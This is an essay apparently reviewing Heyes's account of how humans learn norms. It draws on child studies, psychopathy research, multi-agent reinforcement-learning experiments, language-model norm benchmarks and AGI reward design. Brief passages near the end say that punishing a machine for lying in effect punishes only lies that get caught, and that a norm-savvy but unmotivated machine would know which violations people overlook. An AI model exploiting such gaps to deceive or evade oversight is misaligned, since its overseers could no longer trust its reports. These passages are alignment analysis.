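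An experiment with children bears more directly on learning norms. Researchers changed children's automatic attitudes to two invented groups by telling them that the Squarefaces were good and the Thinfaces were bad, but repeatedly showing the groups alongside pleasant or unpleasant things had no such effect. Conditioned reinforcement, which Heyes relies on to explain how standing up becomes enjoyable, should have made the repeated pairings work. The experiment suggests that a statement can quickly change attitudes that many pairings fail to change, though it does not show that conditioning never works in children.

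Carruthers also cites the choice effect, in which people who have to choose between two things they like equally come to prefer the one they chose. The effect occurs in people with severe amnesia, who soon forget choosing, and in infants in their second year. Tricking people into thinking they made a choice works just as well. Carruthers suggests that people see themselves choose something, infer that it must be better, and come to like it more as a result. He acknowledges that nobody has tested this explanation.

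Carruthers's mechanism would fill the gap in Heyes's account of guilt. On his view, falling short of an expectation feels bad because the person believes that falling short is bad.

He also gives a reason to doubt that values disappear when rewards do. In animal experiments, a learned reward that seems to have lost its value can regain it immediately when the original reward returns. The animal appears to have learned that the reward is unavailable for now, without forgetting its value. A single number that shrinks with each unrewarded occasion, like the one for the girl whose visitors ignore her, cannot reproduce this. If children learn in the same way, one smile might restore a habit that had seemed lost. That part of the argument helps Heyes, since other animals share this kind of learning.

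The case for inheritance is the weakest part of the proposal. Carruthers knows of no evidence that other animals have placebo effects based on belief, but he notes that few people have looked. He also argues that if the effect were a by-product of general intelligence, more intelligent people should respond more strongly to placebos, and he knows of no evidence that they do. But differences between people are a poor guide to the effect's origin, because a brain change shared by all humans could have produced it without making it vary with intelligence.

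If Carruthers is right, the kit needs another item, but not one specific to norms. The same mechanism would affect food, pain and music, and he is unsure whether to call it nativist. Since he describes it as strengthening an existing influence, Heyes could add it to her list without giving up the claim that inherited changes were matters of degree.

### Whether selection would have left norms to culture

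In *Culture-gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, Chudek and Henrich (2011) argue that the remaining premise, that selection added nothing specific to norms, is probably false. Culture is part of the environment in which natural selection acts. Once groups had norms and punished people who broke them, anyone who learned norms quickly would have stayed out of trouble and kept more partners. They think humans consequently evolved adaptations for working out their community's standards, remembering, following and enforcing them, and dealing with violations.

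Carruthers explains why selection might have favoured caring about norms as well as knowing them. Someone who complies only when it pays has to stay on guard and will slip when tempted. Neighbours are also likely to notice that he is pretending. In a small group where everybody expects the same conduct, a person who simply wants to behave properly avoids both problems.

Heyes accepts that norms affected survival and reproduction, but thinks cultural selection could have had the same effect as genetic selection. Groups whose members had better ways of thinking about norms would have passed those ways on to more people. She and her opponents therefore agree about much of the selection pressure but disagree about whether genes or teaching preserved the result.

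#### Time for genes to catch up

Critics object that a useful gadget would have become largely inherited through genetic assimilation, in which selection favours genes that reduce the experience needed to develop a trait. If every child had to learn from scratch how to recognise a norm, a child born needing slightly less experience would make fewer harmful mistakes, and her descendants might need even less.

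This objection doesn't apply to reading, which is too recent. Writing is about 200 generations old, if a generation lasts 25 years, and for most of that time few people could read. Norms may be far older. The philosopher Ross Pain used stone tools to estimate that a norm gadget first appeared between 1.7 million and 300,000 years ago. Even the later date would allow 12,000 generations. Heyes points out that such estimates depend on large assumptions about what kind of thinking a tool required. She is also unsure whether an early date makes a gadget more or less likely, though it would at least give genetic assimilation time to happen.

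One of her replies is that learning norms from other people may have been so easy and reliable that genes could add little. A rough calculation shows how reliable it would need to be. Suppose one child in 100 fails to learn norms well, and that this halves the number of children she later has. A mutation that prevented the failure without other harmful effects would give its carriers an average advantage of half a percent. By a standard approximation in population genetics, such a mutation would take around 4,000 generations to spread through a population of 10,000, if it wasn't lost by chance while still rare. Over 12,000 generations, cultural learning would therefore have to be very reliable to leave genes with little to add. The calculation cannot show that a suitable mutation ever arose, and that may be the bigger obstacle to genetic change.

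#### Snakes and poisoned food

Heyes prefers to look at what selection did in cases where researchers have good evidence. One is people's readiness to fear snakes, and another is taste aversion. A rat that falls ill after tasting something new will avoid the taste, but less readily avoids a sound or light that came with it. Experiments on evolving fruit flies suggest that genetic assimilation can produce such ready learning.

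After reviewing 50 years of this research, Heyes and two colleagues concluded that selection had changed the inputs and outputs of learning, but not the core process. For example, it changed how easily snakes attract attention, but telling people that a snake is harmless changes their fear of it as readily as similar information changes their fear of other things. Heyes argues that gadgets are core processes, so this evidence doesn't suggest that genes would have taken them over.

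The argument is reasonable, but it generalises from fear and food to learning norms, which is quite different. A child has to work out whom a rule covers, when it applies and what counts as breaking it, whereas a rat only needs to find out which taste came before the illness. Selection therefore had more to improve in the core process for learning norms.

Even if Heyes is right about core processes, her reply does not rule out small inherited traits specific to norms. Selection could have made children notice a rebuke more readily than other unpleasant sounds, just as it made snakes easy to notice. The evidence about snakes counts against a norm database like the one Sripada and Stich describe, but it makes a small addition like this more plausible.

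#### What Heyes could concede

Heyes's account does not require every other human ability to be learned. In her reply she says that explicit thought about norms could be a gadget even if language were an inherited instinct. She makes a similar point about thinking in terms of groups. If Carruthers is right that infants inherit expectations about groups, one source of cultural variation in normative thought would shrink, but others would remain, because societies differ in ecology, structure and the content of their norms.

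These concessions protect the claim that people learn their norm psychology, but not the claim that a small kit is enough. If a child needs an inherited capacity for language to comment on norms, the start-up kit for adult norm-following has to include that capacity. Heyes could then be right that nothing in the genes is specific to norms and still have left far too much out of the kit.

The kit may also be enough for some norms but not others. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that a single system lies behind all norms and expect a mixture of mechanisms that varies between norms and between people. General learning might then be enough for someone to learn how close to stand to a stranger, while following a rule about dividing an inheritance might depend on language, mindreading and ideas about groups.

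### Apes in human homes

An ape raised in a human home gets much of a child's upbringing but lacks the parts of the genetic start-up kit that only humans have. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son Donald, and for nine months they tried to treat the two alike. Gua was at first better than Donald at obeying simple requests and using a spoon, but she never learned to talk.

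Later work confirmed that upbringing matters. In 1993 Michael Tomasello and colleagues compared how well children, chimpanzees and bonobos copied actions. Apes raised by people did about as well as children aged 18 and 30 months, and much better than apes raised by their own mothers. In 2008 Heidi Lyn and colleagues described two bonobos and a chimpanzee that used symbols for "good" and "bad". These results support Heyes's view that rich surroundings can greatly extend what apes achieve through ordinary ape learning. But they come from very few animals, and there is no well-documented case of an ape that grew up to enforce a household's manners as small children do.

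The apes' shortfall shows that a human upbringing is not enough by itself, but not what is missing, since Heyes and the nativists both predict it. On her account apes lack the improved learning and the strong desire for approval, and on the nativist account they also lack a norm mechanism. Dogs want human company much more than most animals do, but they don't settle the matter either, because they differ from children in so many other ways.

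How apes fail to learn norms could be more informative than the fact that they fail. Researchers could teach human-raised apes and young children a household norm, such as waiting to eat until a certain person has sat down, and an equally complicated fact about objects, such as that a box opens only after a certain lamp has come on. They would reward success on both tasks with smiles. If the apes were slower than the children by about the same amount on each, weaker general learning would explain the gap. If they fell much further behind on the norm, they would seem to lack something social. Repeating both tasks with food instead of smiles would then show whether they lacked an interest in approval.

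Even then, people would disagree about whether the apes had learned a norm. Westra and Andrews explain that researchers have credited animals with norms because, for example, capuchin monkeys dislike unequal treatment and chimpanzees try to stop infanticide. Some theorists require an animal to represent a rule, while others look for a certain feeling or for shared goals, so evidence that convinces one group seems irrelevant to another. Heyes's definitions of compliance and enforcement avoid part of the problem because observers can apply them to behaviour alone.

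### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy grow up surrounded by norms and often break them with little sign of remorse. Heyes treats the disorder as evidence that following norms depends on general learning, because people with psychopathy also learn poorly in tasks that have nothing to do with morality. In a typical task, a person has to press a button for symbols that win points and not press it for symbols that lose points. People with psychopathy tend to keep pressing for the losing symbols. They might learn little from being scolded for the same reason.

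The disorder could instead come from a missing social drive. A child who does not care whether people smile or cry will gain little from approval, however well she learns. In the rule for the girl who stands for visitors, poor general learning means a low learning rate, a, while a weak social drive means a low r, the reward value of a smile.

Suppose a slow learner has a normal r of 1 but an a of only 0.02, while an indifferent child has a normal a of 0.2 but an r of only 0.1. After ten smiles, the value of standing is 0.18 for the slow learner and 0.09 for the indifferent child, so neither seems to have learned much. After 100 smiles, it is 0.87 for the slow learner and still only 0.10 for the indifferent child. More practice would therefore help the slow learner but do almost nothing for the indifferent child.

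The second reading has some support. In 2017 Elizabeth O'Nions and colleagues played recordings of laughter to boys with disruptive behaviour. Those who also had the callous traits associated with a risk of psychopathy reported less desire to join in than other boys did. Laughing with others is a common social reward, and it has little to do with the ability to avoid losing points. Both explanations may apply to some people. To separate them, researchers could give the same people the same learning task twice, once for money and once for smiles. Doing poorly both times would point to a general learning problem, and doing poorly only for smiles to a missing drive.

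In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners to sort wrongful acts into those that would be wrong even without a rule against them and those that would not. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Many with high scores had evidently learned what other people regard as wrong. This is easier to explain if they lacked a reason to care than if they were bad at learning in general, though a person can learn what others call wrong without learning much from punishment.

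## What artificial learners show about small kits

Researchers know what an artificial agent starts with because they built it, so they can take out one ingredient, train the agent again and see what it fails to learn. Nobody can do this with a child, for example by removing her liking for smiles without affecting her ability to learn.

Several teams have tried to get artificial agents to follow norms using short lists of ingredients. Their agents also had help that is easy to overlook, such as a sensor that already distinguished other players from obstacles, or a bonus for punishing the right offender. A child has to get the same help from her genes or her upbringing, so a fair comparison with Heyes's kit has to count it among the agents' ingredients.

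### Following an expert who leaves

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, treated imitation as a cognitive gadget in Heyes's sense and looked for a minimal "starter kit" from which an agent could learn it. Their agent moves through a simulated landscape of coloured spheres. It gets 1 point for entering a sphere in the right order and loses 1 for entering a wrong one, but isn't told the order. With five spheres, a random guess is right one time in twelve. An expert, usually a simple program that knows the order, visits the spheres nearby. The agent gets no reward for following the expert.

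The researchers trained versions of the agent that each lacked one ingredient.

| Ingredient | What it provided | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A record of earlier events in the episode | The agent scored zero |
| Expert | A demonstration of the right order | The agent learned to avoid the spheres and scored zero |
| Attention objective | Training in predicting where the expert was | The agent ignored the expert and scored zero |
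| Expert's disappearance | Practice at continuing alone | The agent could follow but not carry on alone |
| Gradually harder worlds | Tasks suited to the agent's current ability | The agent learned much less from the expert in complex worlds |

They measured cultural transmission (CT) by how much the expert improved the agent's score. Let E be the expert's own score. Let A_full, A_half and A_solo be the agent's scores when the expert stays throughout, leaves halfway through and never appears. Then

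CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E.

An agent that ignores the expert has a CT of about 0. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but cannot find the route alone scores E when the expert stays throughout and half of E when the expert leaves halfway. Its CT is therefore ½ + ¼ = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route gets close to 1.

In a simple world with four spheres, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, and then approached 1 as it learned to remember. CT later fell back toward 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by experiment and no longer needed the expert. A child learning norms can't become independent of other people in this way, because the right answer depends on what those people approve of.

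Bhoopchand and colleagues also checked that the agent was copying. Every correct order works equally well in reverse, and the expert demonstrated only one direction. The agent went in that direction in every circuit it completed across 1,000 trials. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent copied that too and kept repeating it after the expert had gone. Bhoopchand and colleagues explain that the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. Its network had also stopped learning by the time of the test, so losing points could not weaken the habit.

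#### What the list leaves out

Two items on the list, the attention objective and memory, resemble parts of Heyes's kit. The agent also learned to copy without a liking for approval, which suggests that a learner can acquire this skill without social motivation if copying brings other rewards.

However, the designers gave the agent more than a newborn's pull toward faces. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the work, explains that the agent sees by sending out a 14 by 14 grid of rays. Each ray detects whether it hits terrain, an obstacle, a sphere or another player, so the agent never has to learn what another player looks like. During training, a separate sensor gave the exact position of the nearest player, and the attention objective used that position as the correct answer. The experts also never drove the learner away, so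 the designers in effect supplied tolerance.

The earlier version also explains when reward can teach an agent to copy. The expert has to reveal something the agent can't see for itself. If the agent can see everything that affects its reward, and can store a separate value for every situation, the expert's behaviour adds nothing useful. Norms meet this condition well, because a newcomer can't see a rule but can see people following it. Still, the order of the spheres is a fact about the game, and no other player objects if the agent gets it wrong. The experiment is therefore more relevant to how children learn skills from others than to why they comply with norms.

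#### A harder game

Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, looked for the same effect in a survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting coal and making tools. They used an earlier social learning method without the full list of ingredients above. CT was −0.056 with the basic method and −0.010 with an added objective meant to encourage social learning. Both were within the margin of error of zero, and they concluded that existing methods did not help agents learn from experts in this game.

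The result is weaker than it looks, because the agents had almost nothing to gain from copying the expert. An agent that couldn't see the expert averaged 15.44 achievements, compared with 15.84 for the expert. Even an agent that matched the expert would have had a CT of only about 0.025, well below the margin of error of 0.08. A better test would need a much more skilled expert.

The agents did benefit from one another in a simpler way. When they used a crafting table, another agent had built it more than 90 percent of the time. People also inherit a great deal through objects others leave behind, but a tool can be useful to someone who knows nothing about its maker's norms.

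### Finding hands by what they move

A baby has to learn what other people look like before she can copy them. Hands are especially hard to recognise because they change shape constantly and take up little of the visual field. *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* summarises a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman in which a single built-in cue starts this learning. The cue is a "mover" event, in which a moving part of the image touches a still part and makes it move or change, as when a hand picks up a cup.

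The program needs no built-in concept of a hand or a cup. It divides the picture into small squares and looks for one that looks different after motion has entered and left it. It treats whatever moved as a probable hand, follows it for up to two seconds and uses the resulting images as examples of hands.

In *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition*, Harari (2012) compared this cue with more general ones on video of people walking about and handling objects. The table shows what share of the top 2,500 detections from each cue were hands.

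| Cue | Hands among the guesses |
|---|---|
| Mover events, with tracking | 64.7% |
| Points that change sharply in both space and time | 38.1% |
| Fastest motion | 16.8% |
| Image fragments typical of people | 1.8% |
| Parts that stand out from their surroundings | 0.5% |
| Anything that looks like an object | 0.2% |

A detector trained on the mover examples was at first very accurate but found few hands. When Harari set it to find only 2 percent of the hands in new videos, 97 percent of its detections were correct. It then improved by using the hands it recognised by shape to learn where hands tend to be in relation to the face and shoulders, and using those positions to find hands with unfamiliar shapes. After three rounds of this, it did almost as well as a detector trained on examples that people had labelled.

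Removing either tracking or information about the rest of the body largely stopped the improvement after the first round. Harari also replaced the mover examples with video that adults had filmed of their own hands from near their heads. At the same 2 percent setting, only about 15 percent of that detector's guesses were correct. Watching one's own hands therefore seems a poor substitute for watching other people use theirs, at least for this program.

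The program also used mover events to learn where people were looking. People usually look at an object just before they touch it, so the program paired an image of the face from shortly before each event with the direction of the object. Its estimates for new people were within 20 degrees of the right direction 71 percent of the time. Two adults who saw the same small, blurry images were that accurate 70 and 81 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for guessing. This result helps to explain the ability to read head direction, which Triesch and colleagues' simulated baby had from the start.

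The program had a lot of other help, including a ready-made face detector, a way of measuring motion and a camera that never moved. The face detector is much more capable than a preference for three dark blobs.

Harari concluded that general learning does not produce concepts such as "hand" without cues specific to them. His comparisons support this for the methods available in 2012, but more powerful general learning might not need such cues. If babies rely on mover events, Heyes's list needs another item, though a modest one that is not specific to norms.

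### Paying agents to punish

Recognising hands and gaze could help a child see who is doing what to whom, but she also needs some reason to care. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied how agents might learn both to follow and to enforce a food taboo. Eight agents at a time collect berries, which come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to work, after which every berry is worth only 1 point to the poisoned agent. By then the agent has eaten so many berries that it can hardly tell which one poisoned it.

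Any agent can fire a beam that costs it 20 points and costs its target 35. The researchers trained separate groups under three conditions:

- No berry is taboo.
- Eating the poisonous berry marks the eater with a colour that the others can see. An agent that hits a marked eater receives 35 points, for a profit of 15.
- Eating one particular harmless berry also produces a mark, which makes it the subject of a "silly rule".

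Without a taboo, the agents quickly stopped firing at one another and never learned to avoid the poison. With one taboo, they first became good at hitting marked agents, and only then began to avoid the poisonous berry. Groups with a second, silly taboo avoided the poison even better. They also earned more in total for a while in the middle of training, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Some groups with one taboo went back to punishing innocent agents, but no groups with two did.

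The published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), attributes the benefit to practice. A pointless rule gives agents more chances to learn how to enforce rules, which helps them enforce the important one better.

These agents had no concept of a rule and no built-in wish to follow one, which fits Heyes's claim that compliance and enforcement need neither. But the game's code set what was forbidden, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers. The condition without a taboo removed the marks and the rewards together, so we can't tell from it whether marks alone would have been enough. That seems unlikely, because an agent that loses 20 points by punishing and gets nothing back has little reason to do it again.

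Köster and colleagues' experiment shows that ordinary reward learning can produce norm enforcement when enforcement is rewarded. Children rarely get a prize for scolding someone who breaks a norm. An adult's smile could serve as the reward, but only if it comes often enough and the child values it enough. The experiment does not show whether approval in real families meets these conditions.

The order of learning also differs from Heyes's account, in which early enforcement builds on early compliance. The agents learned to enforce first because they were all beginners, and none had a reason to comply until another agent could punish it. A child joins people who already enforce their norms, so she can learn to comply before she can enforce them.

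### A built-in reward for punishing with the group

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed from the game both the rule defining what was forbidden and the reward for punishing. Their agents had to work out from one another's behaviour what the group disapproved of.

In one game, the agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. The more berries of one colour, the faster that colour grows, so everyone does best if they all plant the same one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. All of them would rather eat than plant. Each agent takes the colour of the berry it last planted, or turns grey if it has been eating without planting. Agents can zap one another, and a second zap soon after the first takes 10 points from the target.

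Each agent has a classifier, which is a part of its program that sorts what it sees into categories. The classifier learns from a public record of every opportunity to punish, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. It then estimates the probability, p, that the group would punish the behaviour in front of the agent. If the agent fires, it receives an extra reward of

+α if p is at least 0.5, or −β if p is less than 0.5.

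If the agent doesn't fire, it receives no extra reward. In the main experiments, β was twice α, so the agent lost twice as much reward for punishing someone the group would have spared as it gained for agreeing with the group.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times. Groups with the classifier and the extra reward filled more than half of the berry patches with one colour on average, and they earned more than groups without them. They didn't zap one another noticeably more often, so the improvement must have come from a change in whom they zapped. Agents with the classifier and the extra reward also earned more in a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

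Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred. If the agents happened to plant blue and punish idlers early on, their classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the extra reward then reinforced the pattern. Human groups can also get stuck with customs that suit nobody.

#### Whether this is Heyes's kit

The extra reward is a drive specific to norms. The agent is rewarded for punishing whoever the group would punish, without having learned to value doing so and without receiving approval afterwards. Nothing in Heyes's kit does this. The classifier is also dedicated to approval and disapproval. Together they resemble Sripada and Stich's two mechanisms, except that these agents have no built-in motive to comply and do so only to avoid being zapped.

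The experiment therefore shows that a norm-specific kit can work, but not that learners need one. The comparison groups lacked both the extra reward and the classifier's advice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A test of Heyes's account would replace the reward with more general ones, such as approval from bystanders or discomfort at unexpected behaviour. It would also add one new agent to a group that had already settled on a colour, because children join groups that already have norms.

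Vinitsky and colleagues tried three changes in the pollution game:

- If the classifier went on learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. In the main experiments the researchers had stopped its learning partway through.
- If agents learned only from punishments they saw themselves, they did better than agents without the classifier, but worse than agents with the full public record.
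- If α and β were equal, earnings fell slightly.

The first result is a version of the problem of what happens when rewards stop. Vinitsky and colleagues are not sure of the cause, but the classifier may forget what the group used to punish because nobody gets punished once everybody complies. Halting the classifier's learning preserved what it had learned, as Sripada and Stich's norm database would. On Heyes's account, which has no such database, a norm needs occasional violations, stories or reminders to persist.

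The second result is closer to a child's situation, because no child has a complete record of who scolded whom. Gossip might supply some of the missing information, but a child needs language to follow it.

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) connects these simulations with an older theory in which a norm works as a shared signal. At a traffic light, for example, each driver does best to obey the signal as long as the others do. The theory explains why a norm can last once people follow it, but a newcomer still has to learn what the signal is.

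### Newcomers who have read about everything

By 2026 some researchers were testing norm learning with language models, AI systems that first learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the agents' instructions state the norms, so the agents don't have to discover them. The agents compete and can report one another. In the simplest version, any reported agent is removed and earns nothing more, which gives agents a selfish reason to report rivals, even ones that have done nothing wrong.

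*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a task much closer to a child's. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a post office, where six to ten agents are going about their business under an unstated rule. The researchers invented 50 arbitrary rules so that a model could not recall them from its training data. A rule might forbid using a certain door or require people to queue in a zigzag. The simulation lets the newcomer break the rule, but anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see.

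The newcomer had 200 steps to work out the rule while pursuing its own goals. The researchers then tested it in new situations, where it could not revise its final guess about the rule. They designed each test so that the shortest route would break the rule. To succeed, the newcomer had to finish its task without any violations.

The study tested several language models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best model succeeded in 55.3 percent of tests. Models could sometimes correct themselves after receiving an X, but they struggled to learn from the behaviour and punishment of others. More capable models have appeared since, so the 55.3 percent score may be out of date.

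At each step, the models received a written description of where every agent was, what it did and whether it was punished. They also had a lasting record of the violations they had seen, though only the last ten steps in full. A failure to see or notice the punishments therefore can't easily explain why they learned so little from them. The Victorian girl needs this ability to learn from observed punishments if she is to learn from the frown her brother gets.

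A nativist could say that the models lack a mechanism for acquiring norms, while Heyes would emphasise that they also lack a child's years of practice at learning from what happens to other people. Li and colleagues tried to supply some of this practice by giving a model further training in predicting which actions were allowed, both for itself and for others. This helped somewhat, but it hardly improved learning from other agents' behaviour. The result counts against the idea that a little practice is enough, though the training was brief compared with a childhood.

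### Knowing what is appropriate

Language models do much better with norms that people have written about. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 cases, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 cases for appropriateness, from 0 to 9, then asked language models to predict the average rating for every case.

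GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any of the 555 people's own ratings. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 percent of the people, GPT-5 better than 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0 percent.

The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting an average while the people were giving their own opinions. A woman who thinks reading in church is fine may know that most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues reply that people giving such ratings are mostly reporting a shared standard. This is partly true, but it is hard to separate those reports from personal opinion. The models' accuracy is impressive even without the comparison, since GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average ratings.

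The model's mistakes were sometimes large. It rated the appropriateness of waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, while people rated it at 7.72. It rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, perhaps because they were thinking of prayer books. The models tended to make similar mistakes, which suggests that their training material leaves out or misrepresents some of the same things.

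These results show that a learner can acquire detailed knowledge of norms without a bias toward faces or voices or a desire for smiles. Strimling and colleagues credit text alone, which is slightly too strong, since developers had also trained these models on people's judgements of their answers, and had trained Gemini on images and sound. But text is by far the most likely source of the models' knowledge of specific norms, such as those about belching in a lift.

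For Heyes, this is good evidence of wealth of the stimulus. What people say and write contains enough information for a general learner to work out a society's everyday norms. This evidence doesn't show that a child could do the same from what she hears, because a language model reads thousands of times more words than she will hear in her childhood. Much of the text it reads was also written by adults who could explain what one ought to do. A toddler learns a good deal about norms before she can follow such explanations, and her attention to faces and voices may matter most then.

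### Knowing a norm and wanting to follow it

Predicting that people disapprove of shouting in church is different from keeping quiet there. The study of prisoners with psychopathy suggests that a person can do the first without the second, and in a language model the two start out separate. A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a sermon or a stream of insults, depending on which it is given. It may also have learned to predict that people would find the insults unacceptable, which would help it make them more realistic.

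Developers supply much of the compliance later. They train the model on examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly. This training is easier because the model can already identify, to some extent, what counts as rude or dishonest. But that ability doesn't determine whether the training produces compliance. Developers could use the same method to reward rudeness, and a model that had learned the norms well would probably learn to break them quickly.

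This later training resembles the approval that teaches the Victorian girl to stand, and in both cases the people giving the rewards already have a norm psychology of their own. But developers also set the size of the reward for each answer, while the girl's grandmother can decide when to smile but not how much her granddaughter values the smile.

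## What a designer of AGI drives would have to specify

A designer who wanted to give a machine Heyes's start-up kit would have to specify much more than the size of each reward. Heyes describes the kit in phrases such as "greater sensitivity to social rewards", which the designer would have to turn into a program. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward and punishment, that phrase belongs in the reward function, the rule that sets which events reward or punish the learner and by how much.

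Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, explains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that mistakes in this rule matter so much because it largely determines what a program ends up doing, even though it takes up a tiny part of the code. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing them, and its designers could reward it with +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. If they swapped the signs, the same learning process would make it superb at losing. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

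### Five blanks to fill

For each drive in the kit, a designer would have to write down:

- the event that sets it off, described in terms of something the machine can detect
- the signal that follows, such as a reward or a turn of the head
- how strong the signal is, how soon it comes and how quickly it fades
- the learning algorithm that the signal acts on
- the upbringing that the designer is counting on

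A designer can easily choose the wrong event to punish. Byrnes points out that the sensible-sounding rule of punishing a machine for lying is in practice the same as punishing it for getting caught, because a program can punish only the lies it detects.

Strength can decide whether a drive affects behaviour at all. Suppose a delivery robot earns 5 points for arriving on time, and cutting through a neighbour's garden raises its chance of doing so from 60 to 90 percent. The short cut is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, but the neighbour resents it and, when at home, frowns at the robot. If a frown subtracts 1 point, the robot will take the short cut. If a frown subtracts 2 points, the robot will stay on the road, unless the neighbour is out half the time, which lowers the expected penalty to 1 point. Heyes's kit doesn't specify how many points a frown should subtract.

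The table compares her three components with the list.

| | Social motivation and tolerance | Attention to faces and voices | Learning and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Known: smiles, attention, responses to the baby. Blank: which of these please a baby before any learning | Known: face-like patterns, speech and similar calls. Blank: whether any top-heavy pattern would do | Anything the learner notices |
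| Signal | Known: reward, and less anger. Blank: whether tolerance is weak anger or good self-control | Known: turning toward the face, working to hear the voice. Blank: whether looking is itself rewarding | Known: prediction error. Blank: what else drives learning |
| Strength and timing | Known: supposedly more than in apes. Blank: every number | Known: how far newborns turn, and roughly when this fades. Blank: how newborn apes compare | Known: rough gaps between children and apes. Blank: how much of each gap is inherited |
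| Learning algorithm | Known: conditioned reinforcement. Blank: why learned rewards don't wear off | Known: reward learning can build gaze-following. Blank: how babies learn to recognise people | Known: a family of rules. Blank: which rule, and how it handles order and planning |
| Upbringing | Known: patient adults who already follow norms. Blank: how often they must react | Known: people close by. Blank: how many rival attractions a baby can have | Known: years of talk, play and correction. Blank: the least that works |

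The psychological accounts are most precise about attention and least precise about social motivation. Attention is where an engineer needs the least help, since ordinary software already finds faces and recognises speech, but social motivation would have to give the machine its reason to comply with norms.

The kit is a list of changes to an ape, so someone designing a machine would also have to supply whatever the kit assumes the ape already has. If babies learn to like smiles through bodily care, a machine that is never hungry or cold could not learn to like them this way, and its designer would have to find a substitute. Tolerance might be easier, because a machine would not be prone to anger unless someone built it that way.

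### Learning norms and caring about them

A system can know a norm without caring about it. It can also have every reason to follow a norm but fail to work out what the norm is. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reports the second failure in language models.

In one experiment, a newcomer had to answer difficult exam questions alongside two agents that already belonged to a group. The agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer obeyed an unstated rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise it received the words "No response." The experiment used 48 arbitrary rules that the models were unlikely to have met in training. The newcomer was a small model that answered much better with the others' help, and its instructions encouraged it to take part. But when it had only a memory of the last ten debates, its accuracy stayed below 30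 percent. Using a far stronger model made little difference.

Newcomers did better when the researchers added a "normative module", a separate component that analyses the group's behaviour and rewrites the newcomer's answers to fit. But the modules had trouble telling rules from habits. In one test, the group required a certain symbol, but its members also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using the word "velmish". One module treated the symbol and all the habits as required in every answer. The copying continued even when the researchers penalised it. Children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues note that they do so because they take the actions for norms, and that they copy less when there is another explanation or when copying has drawbacks.

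A designer would have to specify both what enables a machine to learn norms and what makes it care about them, and most of Heyes's kit helps only with learning. A machine that learns norms well but has little motivation to follow them could be worse than one that lacks both the ability and the motivation, because it would know which violations people overlook.

### A learning part and a steering part

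Byrnes has tried to supply the missing details for social motivation. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a revised version of a 2024 essay, starts by dividing the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, begins with random settings and builds a person's whole understanding of the world. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on logic fixed by the genes and produces rewards, feelings and reflexes. For example, one group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

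Heyes could accept much of this. Byrnes rejects the idea that people inherit specialised modules for thinking, and he expects children to learn their concepts of other people and of norms. But he thinks genes build specific circuits for social feelings. He also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain is a reinforcement learner, partly because some define the term more broadly than others.

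The division creates what he calls the symbol grounding problem. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a chapter of his introduction to AGI safety, gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that the listener is stupid. The pattern of cortical activity that represents the listener's understanding of the remark has to trigger a hurt feeling in the steering part. Genes can't wire the two together in advance, because the pattern depends on what the listener has learned about Rita, politics and grammar. Appealing to learning doesn't solve the problem either, because learning needs a signal that marks the right moments, and whatever sends that signal would already have to detect an insult.

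Engineers face a similar problem with a machine that learns its own concepts, because its concept of approval would be a set of unlabeled numbers. Unlike evolution, they can use a language model that already handles words such as "approve" to give out the rewards. But the start-up kit then includes a model trained on a large share of what people have written, which is much more than a few inherited biases.

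#### The gosling and the boot

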